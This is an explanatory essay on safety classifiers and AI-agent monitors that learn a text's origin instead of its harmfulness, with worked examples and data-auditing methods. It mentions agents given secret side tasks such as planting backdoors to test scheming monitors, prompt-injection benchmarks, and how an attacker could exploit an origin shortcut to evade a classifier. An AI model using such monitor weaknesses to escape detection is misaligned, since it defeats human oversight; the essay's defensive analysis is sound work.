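# Safety classifiers that learn to detect provenance instead of harm

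## How a classifier comes to judge origin instead of harm

A safety classifier is a model that scores text or behaviour for a property such as harmfulness, falsehood or misbehaviour. Companies that run chatbots often place one in front of the language model, where it inspects each request and helps decide whether to answer, block or escalate it. Builders usually judge a classifier by how often it flags harmless prompts (false positives) and how often it misses harmful ones (false negatives). *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on an openly released classifier, gives a false positive rate of 4.3% and a false negative rate of 9.5% for the classifier's smaller version, averaged over seven public benchmarks.

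A monitor is a safety classifier that reads what an AI system writes or does. The monitors in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (Storf, Barton-Cooper et al., 2026) read an AI agent's trajectory, the record of its work on a task, with the agent's private reasoning removed, and score how suspicious it is from 1 to 10. A probe is a much smaller classifier, often a linear one, that reads a language model's internal activations instead of its text. The probes in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) performed about as well as medium-sized language models doing the same job. They used roughly a millionth of the compute because the monitored model produces the activations anyway.

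A reward model scores a language model's answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes how developers usually build and use one. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and developers fit a score r so that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B equals σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. A flaw in the reward model can therefore spread, because training pushes the language model towards whatever the reward model wrongly favours.

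All of these classifiers need examples of harmful text, and real ones are hard to get. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* that safety training makes them scarcer, because better-behaved language models produce fewer violations. Many real harmful requests sit in private chat logs, and collecting working instructions for violence or self-harm is itself dangerous. So builders ask a language model to write the examples. They have less reason to generate harmless text, which is plentiful. Deshpande and colleagues replaced only the violating examples in their training sets with generated ones. An OpenAI model wrote 340 prompts for the crime category of the Polish classifier *Baszta* (2026) and 200 for its self-harm category.

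When the harmful examples come mostly from one source and the harmless ones from another, a classifier can score well by recognising the source. This is a case of shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In one of its examples, a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals did badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and could then guess reasonably well from that hospital's pneumonia rate.

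### Four kinds of origin

The origin of a text can mean whether a person or a machine wrote it. Within a single collection, this is often easy to tell. *DACTYL* (2025) cites two detectors that catch at least 99% of machine-written texts in a standard benchmark while wrongly flagging 5% of human ones. *Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025) attributes this to machine-written texts lying close to one another in the measurements that detectors use, while human texts scatter over many styles and subjects. *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models* (Su, Zhuo and colleagues, 2023) found that fake-news detectors have learned to use this cue.

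Origin can also mean which model wrote the text. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify which of five chatbots wrote an answer. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Shuffling the words barely lowered its accuracy, so much of the signal lies in word choice. But accuracy stayed above 90% even after another model rephrased or translated the answers, so paraphrasing alone is a poor way to hide their origin. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) report in *What do Reward Models Memorize?* that reward models also respond to which model wrote a text.

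Each dataset also has its own topics, formatting and selection patterns, regardless of who wrote the individual texts. For *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) assembled a benchmark for detecting attacks on language models. Six of its datasets contain only attacks and five contain only benign text, so knowing which of these eleven a text came from is enough to know its label.

For monitors of AI agents, the most important question of origin may be whether somebody staged the misbehaviour. Storf and colleagues study scheming, in which an agent covertly pursues goals its operators would reject. Current models rarely scheme unprompted, so the researchers gave their test agents a secret second task, such as planting a backdoor, and deleted that instruction from the trajectory before passing it to the monitor. An agent told to misbehave may still act differently from one that does so unprompted,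 and Storf and colleagues acknowledge that real scheming may not look like the induced kind.

In practice, these cues occur together. When one model is instructed to write a batch of harmful prompts for one dataset, those prompts may differ from the harmless text in all four respects. Removing one difference leaves the others in place.

### A training set of 10,000 texts

Suppose a builder has 10,000 training texts, half of them harmful, in these proportions:

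| | Machine-written | Human-written | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Harmless | 500 | 4,500 | 5,000 |

The rule "machine-written means harmful" correctly classifies the 4,500 harmful machine texts and the 4,500 harmless human texts, so it is 90% accurate even though it uses only authorship to predict harm. On a test set with equal numbers of all four combinations of authorship and harm, the same rule is right for only two of them, so its accuracy is 50%.

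If the builder then monitors an AI system's outputs with this rule, the rule will flag every output, because all of them are machine-written. If one output in a hundred is harmful, 99 of every 100 alarms are false.

Moving the cutoff for an alarm cannot help, because the rule gives all of the AI system's outputs the same score. AUROC, the standard measure of ranking quality, is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen harmful example above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The rule's AUROC is 0.90 on the builder's original mixture but 0.5 on the AI system's outputs, where every comparison is a tie.

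The rule flags everything only if the cue carries over from the model that wrote the training examples to the model being monitored, and it may not. *DACTYL* simulated the deployment of machine-text detectors on student essays, and a conventionally trained detector wrongly flagged 91% of human essays at its best setting. So even detectors built to recognize machine text can learn something narrower than "a machine wrote this". A safety classifier that has learned the style of one generator could flag nothing in another model's outputs. Its AUROC would again be about 0.5, but it would miss harmful outputs instead of raising false alarms.

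The fault comes from the imbalance between the cells of the table, not from synthetic data by itself. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o write both the high-stakes and the low-stakes conversations in their training set, so machine authorship could not separate the labels. Their best probe averaged an AUROC above 0.95 on outside development datasets, most of them natural text.

### Why training settles on the easier cue

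Several results suggest that training may not teach the classifier to detect harm, even though the 1,000 texts in the two small cells contradict the origin rule. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish how reliably a feature predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it. They built artificial datasets with two features that each predicted the label 90% of the time, and amplified one of them. Networks relied more on the amplified feature. With 64-fold amplification, they over-relied on it even when it predicted the label only 85% of the time and the other feature predicted it 90% of the time.

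Hermann and colleagues measured this bias as the network's reliance on the easy feature minus the reliance of a statistically optimal classifier. Linear models had almost none, one hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it, and adding depth increased it. Linear probes can still depend on origin despite this result, for two reasons. The optimal classifier also uses a shortcut that predicts the label, so a model with zero bias can rely on origin too. And a probe's inputs are activations from a deep network that has already made some features easier to extract than others.

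*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) attributes part of the preference to how fast a network learns each feature. In the standard approximation for very wide networks, the remaining error along a feature shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where t is training time, η is the learning rate and λ measures how strongly the network responds to that feature across the training data. Features shared by a large cluster of examples have a larger λ. If origin has four times the λ of harm, then when the error along the origin feature has fallen to 1% of its starting value, the error along the harm feature is still about 32% of its starting value. The paper also shows that the dominant feature still has more influence after training ends. A network can fit the training examples that contradict this feature almost perfectly and still fail on new examples of the same kind.

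Both teams worked with images and artificial data, so applying their findings to text is an inference. It is plausible because the origin of a text is easy to detect. Sun and colleagues' classifier identified the source of chatbot answers with about 50% accuracy from a single token, roughly the first word. Harm often depends on the whole passage, since the same words can appear in a threat and in a news report.

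Testing on a random held-out part of the data, as builders commonly do, does not reveal this problem. If this builder holds out 2,000 of the 10,000 texts, about 1,800 of them will again be harmful and machine-written or harmless and human-written, so the origin rule will again score 90%. A larger test set from the same mixture would only make that estimate more precise. Geirhos and colleagues show the same problem in a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left and moons only in the other two corners. The network learned location, so it did well on new images with the same layout but no better than chance when the layout changed. A random split can even make the wrong model look better. A classifier that judged harm with 88% accuracy, whoever wrote the text, would score below the origin rule on the held-out 2,000 texts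 but 38 points above it on the balanced set.

### Partial reliance, and two gaps that measure it

Few classifiers in practice judge by origin alone. One detector that Su and colleagues trained caught 99.9% of machine-written fake news and 78% of human-written fake news. If it had judged only by origin, it would have caught none of the human-written fake news.

Suppose a classifier trained on the 10,000 texts can also detect harm directly, with 80% accuracy and errors that do not depend on origin, and that it weighs the two cues exactly as the training data warrant. Machine authorship multiplies the odds of harm by 9 (4,500 to 500), and appearing harmful multiplies them by 4 (80 to 20). A machine-written text that appears harmless then has odds of harm of 9 to 4, or a 69% probability, so a classifier with a 50% cutoff flags it. A human-written text that appears harmful has a 31% probability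 of harm and passes. The classifier therefore makes the same decision on every text as the crude origin rule.

This classifier is still much better than the crude rule. An AI system's own outputs all have the same author, so the classifier's scores on them vary only with its estimate of harm, and its AUROC is 0.80. It flags every output at the old cutoff but works tolerably at a higher one. The crude rule relies entirely on authorship, so it cannot rank these outputs by harm.

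Two numbers measure how much a classifier's judgments depend on origin. The false-positive gap by origin is the rate at which the classifier flags harmless machine-written text minus the rate at which it flags harmless human-written text. The false-negative gap by origin is the share of harmful human-written text it misses minus the share of harmful machine-written text it misses. Both gaps are 100 percentage points for the crude rule.

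The gaps depend on the cutoff. If the classifier reads harm with 95% accuracy instead of 80% and still weighs both cues as before, the results are:

| Flag when the probability of harm exceeds | False-positive gap | False-negative gap |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 95 points | 5 points |
| 50% | 0 points | 0 points |
| 70% | 5 points | 95 points |

The classifier appears to work well at a cutoff of 50%. Lowering the cutoff to catch more harm makes it flag every harmless machine-written text, while raising it to reduce false alarms makes it miss every harmful human-written text. The gaps in false positives and false negatives between human and machine text therefore need to be measured at the cutoff actually in use. The human and machine texts also need to be comparable within both the harmful and harmless groups. If the harmless machine-written prompts are borderline cases and the human ones are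 recipes, some of the false-positive gap will reflect difficulty rather than origin.

### Faults that look similar

Ordinary errors do not depend on a text's origin. A classifier may misjudge a question about self-harm from someone seeking support, but if difficulty is the only cause, it will misjudge such questions about equally often whoever wrote them. Overfitting, in which a model learns accidental details of individual training examples, lowers the score on a random test split, while reliance on origin does not.

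Deliberate evasion requires an adversary who reworks an attack until it gets through. Fomin treats evasion and failure on unfamiliar data as separate problems that need separate tests. An origin shortcut harms people who are not trying to evade the classifier, such as a user who asks a chatbot to tidy up a harmless message and finds it blocked. But an attacker who discovers that handwritten requests pass can easily use the same shortcut to evade the classifier.

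Reliance on origin is harder to separate from reliance on other surface cues. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes classifiers that react to words like "weapons" or "malware" even in journalism or legal analysis. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports probes that relied on sentence structure. When the researchers replaced the harmful content of malicious prompts but kept the grammar, changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread", the probes' accuracy fell by 60 to 90 percentage points, in one case to 8%. But the benign training prompts came from general instruction collections and the malicious ones from other datasets, so sentence structure may itself have indicated which dataset a prompt came from.

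*Baszta* describes the opposite case. Its training pool contains 1,294 synthetic rows, all phrased as imperative attacks, but 1,122 rows from two other collections are phrased the same way, so a classifier that learned this phrasing would not just be recognising the generator. A cue that is equally common in human and machine text causes errors on both, and the gaps by origin stay near zero. If the cue is more common in one of them, it is both a surface cue and an origin cue, and the gaps measure the resulting errors whichever we call it.

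## Deciding whether origin may count as evidence

In the training set of 10,000 texts, machine authorship predicted harm because of how the builder had collected the examples. Sometimes the same link exists outside the dataset. If language models write most phishing emails and few ordinary ones, machine authorship is evidence of phishing, and a classifier that ignores it discards useful information. So before trying to remove an origin cue, a builder has to decide whether origin may influence the verdict.

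The strength of machine authorship as evidence of harm is the share of harmful texts that are machine-written divided by the share of harmless texts that are machine-written. Multiplying the odds of harm for texts in general by this ratio gives the odds for a machine-written text. If the ratio is 1, knowing that a text is machine-written doesn't change the odds that it is harmful.

### The case for using origin

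Early defences against generated fake news relied entirely on origin. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers et al., 2019) introduced Grover, a language model that writes a news article to fit a given headline. Human raters gave existing propaganda an average trustworthiness score of 2.19 out of 3, and gave Grover's rewrites of it 2.42. The researchers trained classifiers to distinguish Grover's articles from human-written news. A version of Grover adapted for detection and trained on 5,000 Grover articles was right 92% of the time, compared with 73% for the best other model.

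These classifiers only had to separate human-written news from Grover's output, which the researchers treated as fake news, so they never had to judge whether an article was true. This made sense while few honest publishers used language models. Zellers and colleagues believed that people still wrote most disinformation by hand, but machine origin can be strong evidence even then. If machines write 10% of false articles and 0.1% of true ones, a false article is 100 times as likely as a true one to be machine-written. The researchers also saw that the approach could fail, since some sites in their own data published truthful articles generated from templates. They wanted people to stay involved because a platform might flag real news as machine-generated.

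Email spam is a more recent candidate. Researchers at Columbia University estimated that, as of April 2025, language models generated at least 51% of the spam in their dataset and 14% of the business email compromise attacks, which are targeted fraud against companies. These figures are only the numerators of the ratios. The denominator is the share of legitimate email that language models write. If that share is 10%, the ratio is about 5 for spam and 1.4 for the targeted fraud. If it is 25%, the ratios fall to 2 and 0.6, and machine authorship becomes mild evidence that an email is not targeted fraud.

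### The case against

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, tested a case in which honest and dishonest writers use the same language model. They took CNN articles with questions about their content and had the model, Grover, add a one-sentence answer to each question. They discarded the 29% of answers that made no sense and labelled the rest true or false. The true answers represented what an honest user would keep, and the false ones what an attacker would keep. They then trained the largest Grover detector to distinguish the true answers from the false ones.

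The detector reached 71% accuracy, compared with 51% for always guessing the more common label. Part of its accuracy came from answer length. An answer counted as false if any statement in it was false, so false answers tended to be longer, and a classifier that used only length reached 56%. When the researchers restricted the false answers to those of ten words or fewer, the detector's accuracy fell to 62%.

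In another experiment, the researchers falsified New York Times articles by adding and deleting "not" and "no", using a language model to choose plausible places for the additions. The detector was 53% accurate on articles with two such changes and 65% accurate on those with ten. Almost every word in these false articles came from a journalist, so a detector that treats human writing as a sign of truth had little evidence that they were false.

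The same kind of detector recognised authorship very well, and was 95% accurate at spotting human-written articles that ended in a single machine-written sentence. In the question-answering experiment, its accuracy rose from 71% to 83% when the true answers came from people instead of Grover. A benchmark in which people write all the true text therefore makes a detector look better at judging truth than it is. MIT News' *Better fact-checking for fake news* describes one consequence. Grover correctly explained how new data on solar eruptions would help scientists, but the detector called the explanation fake news. Checking facts helped more than judging style. A volunteer who could consult outside sources scored 0.84 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, while one without sources scored 0.68 and the detector scored 0.71.

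True and false machine text may still differ when an attacker tells the model to lie, because the instruction may leave traces. Schuster and colleagues' results don't rule this out. They gave the generator the same prompts for both kinds of user, who differed only in which answers they kept. In *Prompt-Induced Linguistic Fingerprints for LLM-Generated Fake News Detection*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) instructed a language model to rewrite articles as fake news and measured the probability it assigned to each word of the original. Words from fake articles were more probable on average than words from real ones. A classifier using these probabilities separated real from fake news with 90% to 95% accuracy on five datasets in which language models had written both the real and the fake articles.

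That is much better than 71%, but the signal may show that somebody asked for fake news rather than that the news is false. In *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026), four language models were asked to write misleading narratives about recent events, and one of the four then judged which were credible and shareable enough to keep. Two annotators checked 150 of the narratives that were kept and found 114 true, 28 unverifiable, 8 misleading and none verifiably false. A builder who labelled the whole collection "false" would be labelling it by origin.

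### How the evidence decays

Even where origin is good evidence today, its value depends on how many honest writers use AI tools. Suppose a platform receives 1,000 false articles, of which 800 are machine-written, and 9,000 true ones, of which 450 are machine-written. Then 64% of the 1,250 machine-written articles are false. Now suppose more honest writers start using AI tools, until 4,500 of the true articles are machine-written. Only about 15% of machine-written articles are now false, even though the false articles haven't changed.

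| | 450 true articles are machine-written | 4,500 true articles are machine-written |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written articles that are false | 64% (800 of 1,250) | 15% (800 of 5,300) |
| Human-written articles that are false | 2.3% (200 of 8,750) | 4.3% (200 of 4,700) |
| Ratio | 16 | 1.6 |
| Accuracy of the rule "machine-written means false" | 93.5% | 53% |

A classifier trained on the earlier articles has learned to multiply the odds of falsehood by 16. It keeps doing this after the correct factor has dropped to 1.6, and the change can't be detected from its scores alone. It also catches as many false articles as before, so a team that tracks only how much misinformation it removes will see no problem.

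The example also assumes that the platform knows who wrote each article, but in practice it has to rely on a detector. If the detector catches 90% of machine-written articles and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones, only 47% of the articles it flags in the earlier period are false, instead of 64%.

Measured ratios can be much smaller than 16. *Beyond Speculation* (Macko, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) ran two detectors over English-language articles about US elections from 2023. The detectors flagged 3.27% of the fake articles and 2.61% of the real ones as machine-written, a ratio of 1.25. If 10% of all articles are fake, learning that one is machine-written raises the probability that it is fake to only 12%. In a collection of fact-checked social media posts, the detectors flagged 1.36% of posts rated false and 0.76% of posts rated true. That ratio is higher, but the second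 figure represents only about six of 786 posts. The detectors' false positive rates on benchmark data ranged from 0.25% to 5.8%, so humans probably wrote some of the flagged texts. The paper concludes that its results do not show significantly more use of language models for disinformation than for legitimate purposes.

### How much ordinary writing is machine-assisted

Since then, AI-assisted writing has spread widely. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated that about 24% of web pages in a large public archive contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, after correcting for false positives and false negatives. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

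*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower figure of 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. It uses the same archive but counts the pages that one detector flagged, without correcting for the detector's errors. Many of the English-language pages predate modern chatbots. Among pages published after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was over a third. This higher share is more relevant to a classifier that screens incoming text, because that text is mostly new.

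The share is even higher among new articles. The marketing firm Graphite found that 35.9% of new English-language articles were primarily AI-generated a year after ChatGPT's release, and 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026. The example's jump from 5% to 50% is therefore realistic for this kind of text, though Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports that the share has been roughly flat since early 2025.

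Much AI-assisted writing comes from consumers, companies and established institutions rather than content farms. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) estimates that in late 2024, AI assisted with roughly 18% of the text in consumers' financial complaints, up to 24% in corporate press releases and nearly 14% in United Nations press releases. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that a detector labelled 9.1% of newspaper articles from the summer of 2025 as partly or wholly AI-generated.

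None of these figures separates true text from false, and the ratio would still hold if most of the growth were in false text. The available evidence weakly suggests otherwise. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) compared the AI share of new websites with their rate of factual errors, month by month from 2022 to 2025. They found no significant link, although 75% of the US adults they surveyed believed that errors become more frequent as AI content spreads. With only 33 months of data, the comparison could easily have missed a modest effect.

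### Who bears the errors

When origin counts against a text, the false alarms fall on people who use AI to write harmless text. Some of them have good reasons to use it. Dolezal and colleagues point out that these tools can help non-native speakers and people with limited literacy take part in public discussion. *Style as a Confound* (2026) notes that detectors are also more likely to flag the unaided English of people writing in a second language, so these writers may be flagged whether or not they use AI.

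A small amount of AI help can be enough for a detector to flag a person's writing. In *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025), detectors classified 46% of human texts polished by an older model, LLaMA2-7B, as AI-generated, compared with 23% of those polished by the newer DeepSeek-V3. Two people who use AI in the same way can therefore face different risks of being flagged because one has a better tool.

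People who set out to deceive can avoid the penalty. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) describes a market for "humanizers", software that alters AI text to evade detectors, and argues that detection punishes legitimate users while missing cheats who buy such software. Others can write by hand. Their text can mislead readers when a classifier is too ready to accept human prose, as Su and colleagues' detector was when it missed 22% of human-written fake news.

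Penalties for AI use also discourage disclosure, which is already rare. Researchers read 200 newspaper articles that a detector had flagged and found that only seven disclosed AI use. If disclosing AI help makes a text more likely to be blocked, careful writers have a reason not to disclose it.

### Three ways to treat origin

A builder can forbid origin as an input to the verdict. Google takes this approach to search spam. Its earlier policy dealt with automatically generated content, but the rule in *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) covers content mass-produced to manipulate search rankings, "no matter how it's created". Under such a ban, a harmless text gets the same treatment whoever wrote it, and the verdict does not become outdated as writing habits change. However, the builder loses accuracy wherever the ratio is large. The ban is also hard to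 enforce because a text's wording reveals its origin even if the classifier never receives an authorship label, so the builder has to balance the training data and test whether the verdict still depends on origin.

Another option is to report origin as a separate score, next to the score for harm. Origin can matter for other reasons. Schuster and colleagues found style-based detectors effective against machines impersonating human writers, and a moderator may want to know that fifty accounts are posting machine-written variants of one message. With two scores, a reviewer can see which one caused an alarm, and a writer can contest that score. But the origin detector makes its own errors, and reviewers may start to treat a high origin score as proof of wrongdoing. The harm score also must not depend on origin, or origin will count twice.

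The remaining option is to let origin influence the verdict and keep the base rate up to date. This is the most accurate choice if the ratio is large and somebody measures it regularly. The builder can store the ratio outside the classifier and multiply the odds by it, so updating it means changing one number instead of retraining.

Measuring is the hard part, because somebody has to take recent harmful and harmless texts from the platform's own traffic and establish whether a person or a machine wrote each one. Figures for the whole web are a poor substitute, because AI use varies widely between sites. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of it on about 10% of .com pages but only 1% of .gov pages. Measurements also go out of date quickly. Visokay and colleagues found that the machine-written share across the web had recently grown by 8.1 percentage points a year. If the machine-written share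 of true articles in the example rose by that much, from 5% to 13.1%, the share of machine-written articles that are false would fall from 64% to 40% in one year.

For most builders, a harm verdict that ignores origin is the safer default, with a separate origin score if reviewers would use it. Including origin in the verdict makes sense mainly for a narrow stream such as spam, where abuse is heavily automated and the operator can label fresh samples every few weeks.

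Under any of these policies, the human-or-machine cue is useless to a monitor that reads only an AI system's outputs. A machine wrote every output, so the ratio is exactly 1, and updating the base rate cannot change that. Some monitors also read human text, such as a user's request at the start of an agent's trajectory. For these monitors, the cue can help distinguish the user's words from the agent's, but it doesn't indicate whether the agent misbehaved.

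## Checking the data for clues to origin

Developers who want a classifier to judge harm regardless of where an example came from can start checking the data for clues to origin before training. They can tabulate source against label, train a model to recognise the source, train deliberately weak models to predict harm, and then examine which features those weak models use. Simple models are enough for these steps, so the audit takes little compute.

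### Tabulate source against label

The table needs one row per source and one column per label. Sources should be as specific as the records allow, because a single row called "synthetic" can combine several generators and prompts. Empty cells are the first thing to look for, because anything that identifies a source with an empty cell also identifies the label.

Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, audited six benchmarks that test whether a model can recognise a dangerous situation from an image and a request. For one of the six they had merged two collections, MOSSBench and SIUO:

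| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| MOSSBench, benign items | 300 | 0 |
| MOSSBench, contrast items | 0 | 244 |
| SIUO | 0 | 167 |

Every row of the table has an empty cell, so a model's score on the merged set depends partly on how it treats each collection. Barrios and Barrios scored 14 models, and 13 of them rated the unsafe items in SIUO as less risky than those in MOSSBench. They therefore report the two collections separately.

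Having few texts with a given source and label is easier to fix than having none. In the earlier training set of 10,000 texts, the builder could give the 500 harmless machine-written texts more weight. If there were none to weight, the builder would have to find some or drop the machine-written texts altogether.

Counting independent cases as well as rows also helps. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) examines AgentHarm-Traj, a set of 731 steps taken by AI agents. Each step's label can be determined from the subset it belongs to. The 72 harmful interactions average 7.29 steps each and the 125 benign ones only 1.65, so the long harmful interactions dominate any score computed over steps. One monitor's F1 fell from 0.902 to 0.719 when every interaction counted equally.

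### Train a source classifier

The table shows whether origin predicts the label, but not whether a classifier could recognise the origin from the text. To test that, the builder trains a model on the same texts to predict their source. Such a model usually succeeds, as one did with the five chatbots that Sun and colleagues studied. Fomin also found that datasets of prompt attacks were trivially easy to tell apart.

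The builder should run this test on harmful and harmless texts separately. In the set of 10,000, 90% of the harmful texts are machine-written and 90% of the harmless ones are not, so a model that detected harm perfectly but ignored style could still guess authorship with 90% accuracy. Its success wouldn't show whether the texts contain stylistic clues. Testing within the harmful texts alone removes this problem because they all have the same harm label. Always guessing "machine" would still be 90% accurate there, so AUROC is a better measure than accuracy.

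If the source classifier does well, a harm classifier can probably detect origin too. It can use origin as a shortcut if the mix of labels differs between sources, but gains little by doing so if every source has the same mix. A poor result from the source classifier is less conclusive, since a larger model might find a clue that it missed.

A balanced table can also mislead if its rows are too coarse. Suppose one language model wrote both the harmful and the harmless examples, but from a different prompt for each label. Authorship is balanced, but each prompt may produce distinctive phrasing, which would then correlate with the label. The table therefore needs a separate row for each prompt.

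### Train models too weak to judge harm

A weak baseline is a model that lacks information needed to judge harm properly. It may use only a text's length, count words without regard to order, or receive a response without the prompt. The builder trains it on the harm labels and tests it on the same split as the full classifier. If it scores nearly as well, the labels can be predicted without judging harm, so the full classifier's high score is not good evidence that it judges harm.

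The weakest baseline gives the same answer every time. On AgentHarm-Traj, a baseline that labels every step unsafe has an F1 of 0.836, because most steps are unsafe. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe steps, is 50%. A developer who saw only the F1 could mistake this baseline for a decent monitor.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger also looked at LinuxArena, a collection of records of AI agents working in live software systems, some honestly and some while carrying out an attack. They removed duplicates and scored the remaining 576 trajectories by the average length of the agent's commands. Shorter commands indicated an attack, with an AUROC of 0.910. In one part of the data, people wrote the attacks and Claude Opus generated the honest trajectories, so authorship alone would have separated the two. But mixed authorship doesn't explain the whole result, because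 command length still had an AUROC of 0.943 among trajectories from Claude Haiku alone.

An image's dimensions can also reveal its origin. MSSBench chat, one of the benchmarks that Barrios and Barrios audited, took its safe images from a standard photograph collection and its unsafe ones from the web. The rule "unsafe if the longest side exceeds 640 pixels" was right in 82.3% of 1,200 cases. Of seven commercial models, only Claude Opus 5.5 did better, with 88.4%.

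A word-count model, often called a bag of words, is the most useful baseline for text. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) tried one on publicly available safety datasets, and its AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 1.00 on the 14 they could score. Half of the probes trained on these datasets reached an AUROC of at least 0.90 with only 32 labelled examples.

*Baszta* compares a word-count model with a full classifier, a fine-tuned language model. Averaged over harm categories, the word-count model scored 0.868 and the language model 0.911. Both did poorly on a separate Polish dataset, scoring 0.462 and 0.496. The larger model's advantage was about four points on familiar data and three on unfamiliar data.

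A word-count model can score well because some words are real evidence of harm, as swear words are for a profanity classifier. The builder needs to know whether those words would still be good evidence in text from other sources. Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested this with a lookup table on AgentDojo-Traj, another set of agent steps. The table labels a step safe or unsafe according to whether most training steps using the same tool were safe or unsafe. Its F1 was 0.901 when the training and test steps came from the same four domains, such as banking or travel, but 0.495 on a domain missing from training. Only 17.3% of the steps use a tool that also appears in another domain, so the tool names in the table were mostly useless elsewhere.

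Another baseline is a model that sees only part of the input, but how to interpret its results depends on the label. A model can legitimately judge from the response alone whether it contains dangerous instructions, but it shouldn't be able to predict a label that depends on how the prompt and response fit together. In a dataset built by Wu and Wei, a user states a true or false claim, the assistant agrees, and the label is whether the claim is false. The assistant's reply is word for word the same in both examples of each pair, so a model that reads only the reply can do no better than chance.

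Many datasets lack this protection. In HoliSafe, another benchmark in Barrios and Barrios' audit, a model is supposed to judge an image and a request together. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.914 from the request alone, and seven of the 14 models ranked cases better without the image than with it. HoliSafe scores are therefore weak evidence of whether a model understood the scene.

There is no accepted threshold for when the weak baseline's score is too close to the full classifier's. One practical approach is to score the full classifier only on the test cases that the baseline gets wrong. If it does much worse on those cases, it may depend on the same clue as the baseline.

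### Read the strongest features

A word-count model is easy to inspect, because each word has a weight. The builder can also rank words without training a model. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, used a measure called local mutual information:

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) × log( p(y | w) / p(y) )

Here p(w, y) is how often word w occurs together with label y, p(y | w) is the share of the word's occurrences that have this label, and p(y) is the label's overall share. The logarithm measures how strongly the word is associated with the label, and the factor p(w, y) gives more weight to common words.

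Suppose an opening such as "Here is" appears in 1,800 of the 5,000 harmful texts and 20 of the 5,000 harmless ones. Its score for the harmful label, calculated from text counts with natural logarithms, is 0.18 × log(0.989 / 0.5), or about 0.12. A rare word that appears in 20 harmful texts and no harmless ones scores only about 0.001. The rare word is a slightly more reliable sign of harm, but it can help a classifier on very few texts.

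A model's strongest features often show what went wrong. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) describes a benchmark for finding instructions hidden in PDF files. A word-count model scored perfectly on the held-out test data, but its strongest features included words from the wrappers and other synthetic text in the files, so the team presented it only as a comparison, not as a detector.

Style is harder to recognise as a problem than a leftover wrapper. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) examined a model that used word counts to detect whether an attack had made a chatbot produce harmful output. The model gave the most weight to the language of instructions and procedures, so it could flag a text for sounding like a manual. Many of the successful attacks didn't produce text of that kind.

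Sometimes a suspicious feature is relevant to harm. AgentDojo tests whether an agent obeys instructions planted in the data it reads, and its attack templates put the planted text between tags labelled "information". All 352 unsafe steps in AgentDojo-Traj contain these tags somewhere in the record, but so do 321 of the 868 safe ones. A rule that flags every step with the tags catches all the unsafe steps but also wrongly flags 37% of the safe ones. The tags mark text from an external source, which a monitor should take into account, but an attacker outside the benchmark has no reason to use that label.

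Builders can also check which words separate harmful from harmless requests while the data is still being written. Wu and Wei had Claude rewrite harmful requests and give each one a harmless twin that kept as many of the same words as possible. Every minute, a program counted how many pairs had a given word only in the harmful request and how many had it only in the harmless one. When one count exceeded the other by 30, later pairs had to use the word on the side with the lower count. Some words still ended up unbalanced. Across about 520,000 pairs, the harmful count for "never" exceeded the harmless count by 13,896, which an editing pass cut to 7,377.

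### What the clues look like in AI-text detectors

Some of the clearest clues come from the data used to train detectors of AI-written text. Dingfelder and Riess (2025), in *Sure! Here's a short and concise title for your paper*, searched DetectRL, a benchmark for such detectors, for phrases that a chatbot's reply had left in the data. These included stock openings, refusals and repeated bits of the prompt. Each of four models had written 14,000 texts:

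| Model | Texts with a tell-tale pattern | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-instant | 13,796 | 98.5% |
| Google PaLM | 4,252 | 30.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 1,990 | 14.2% |
| ChatGPT | 287 | 2.1% |

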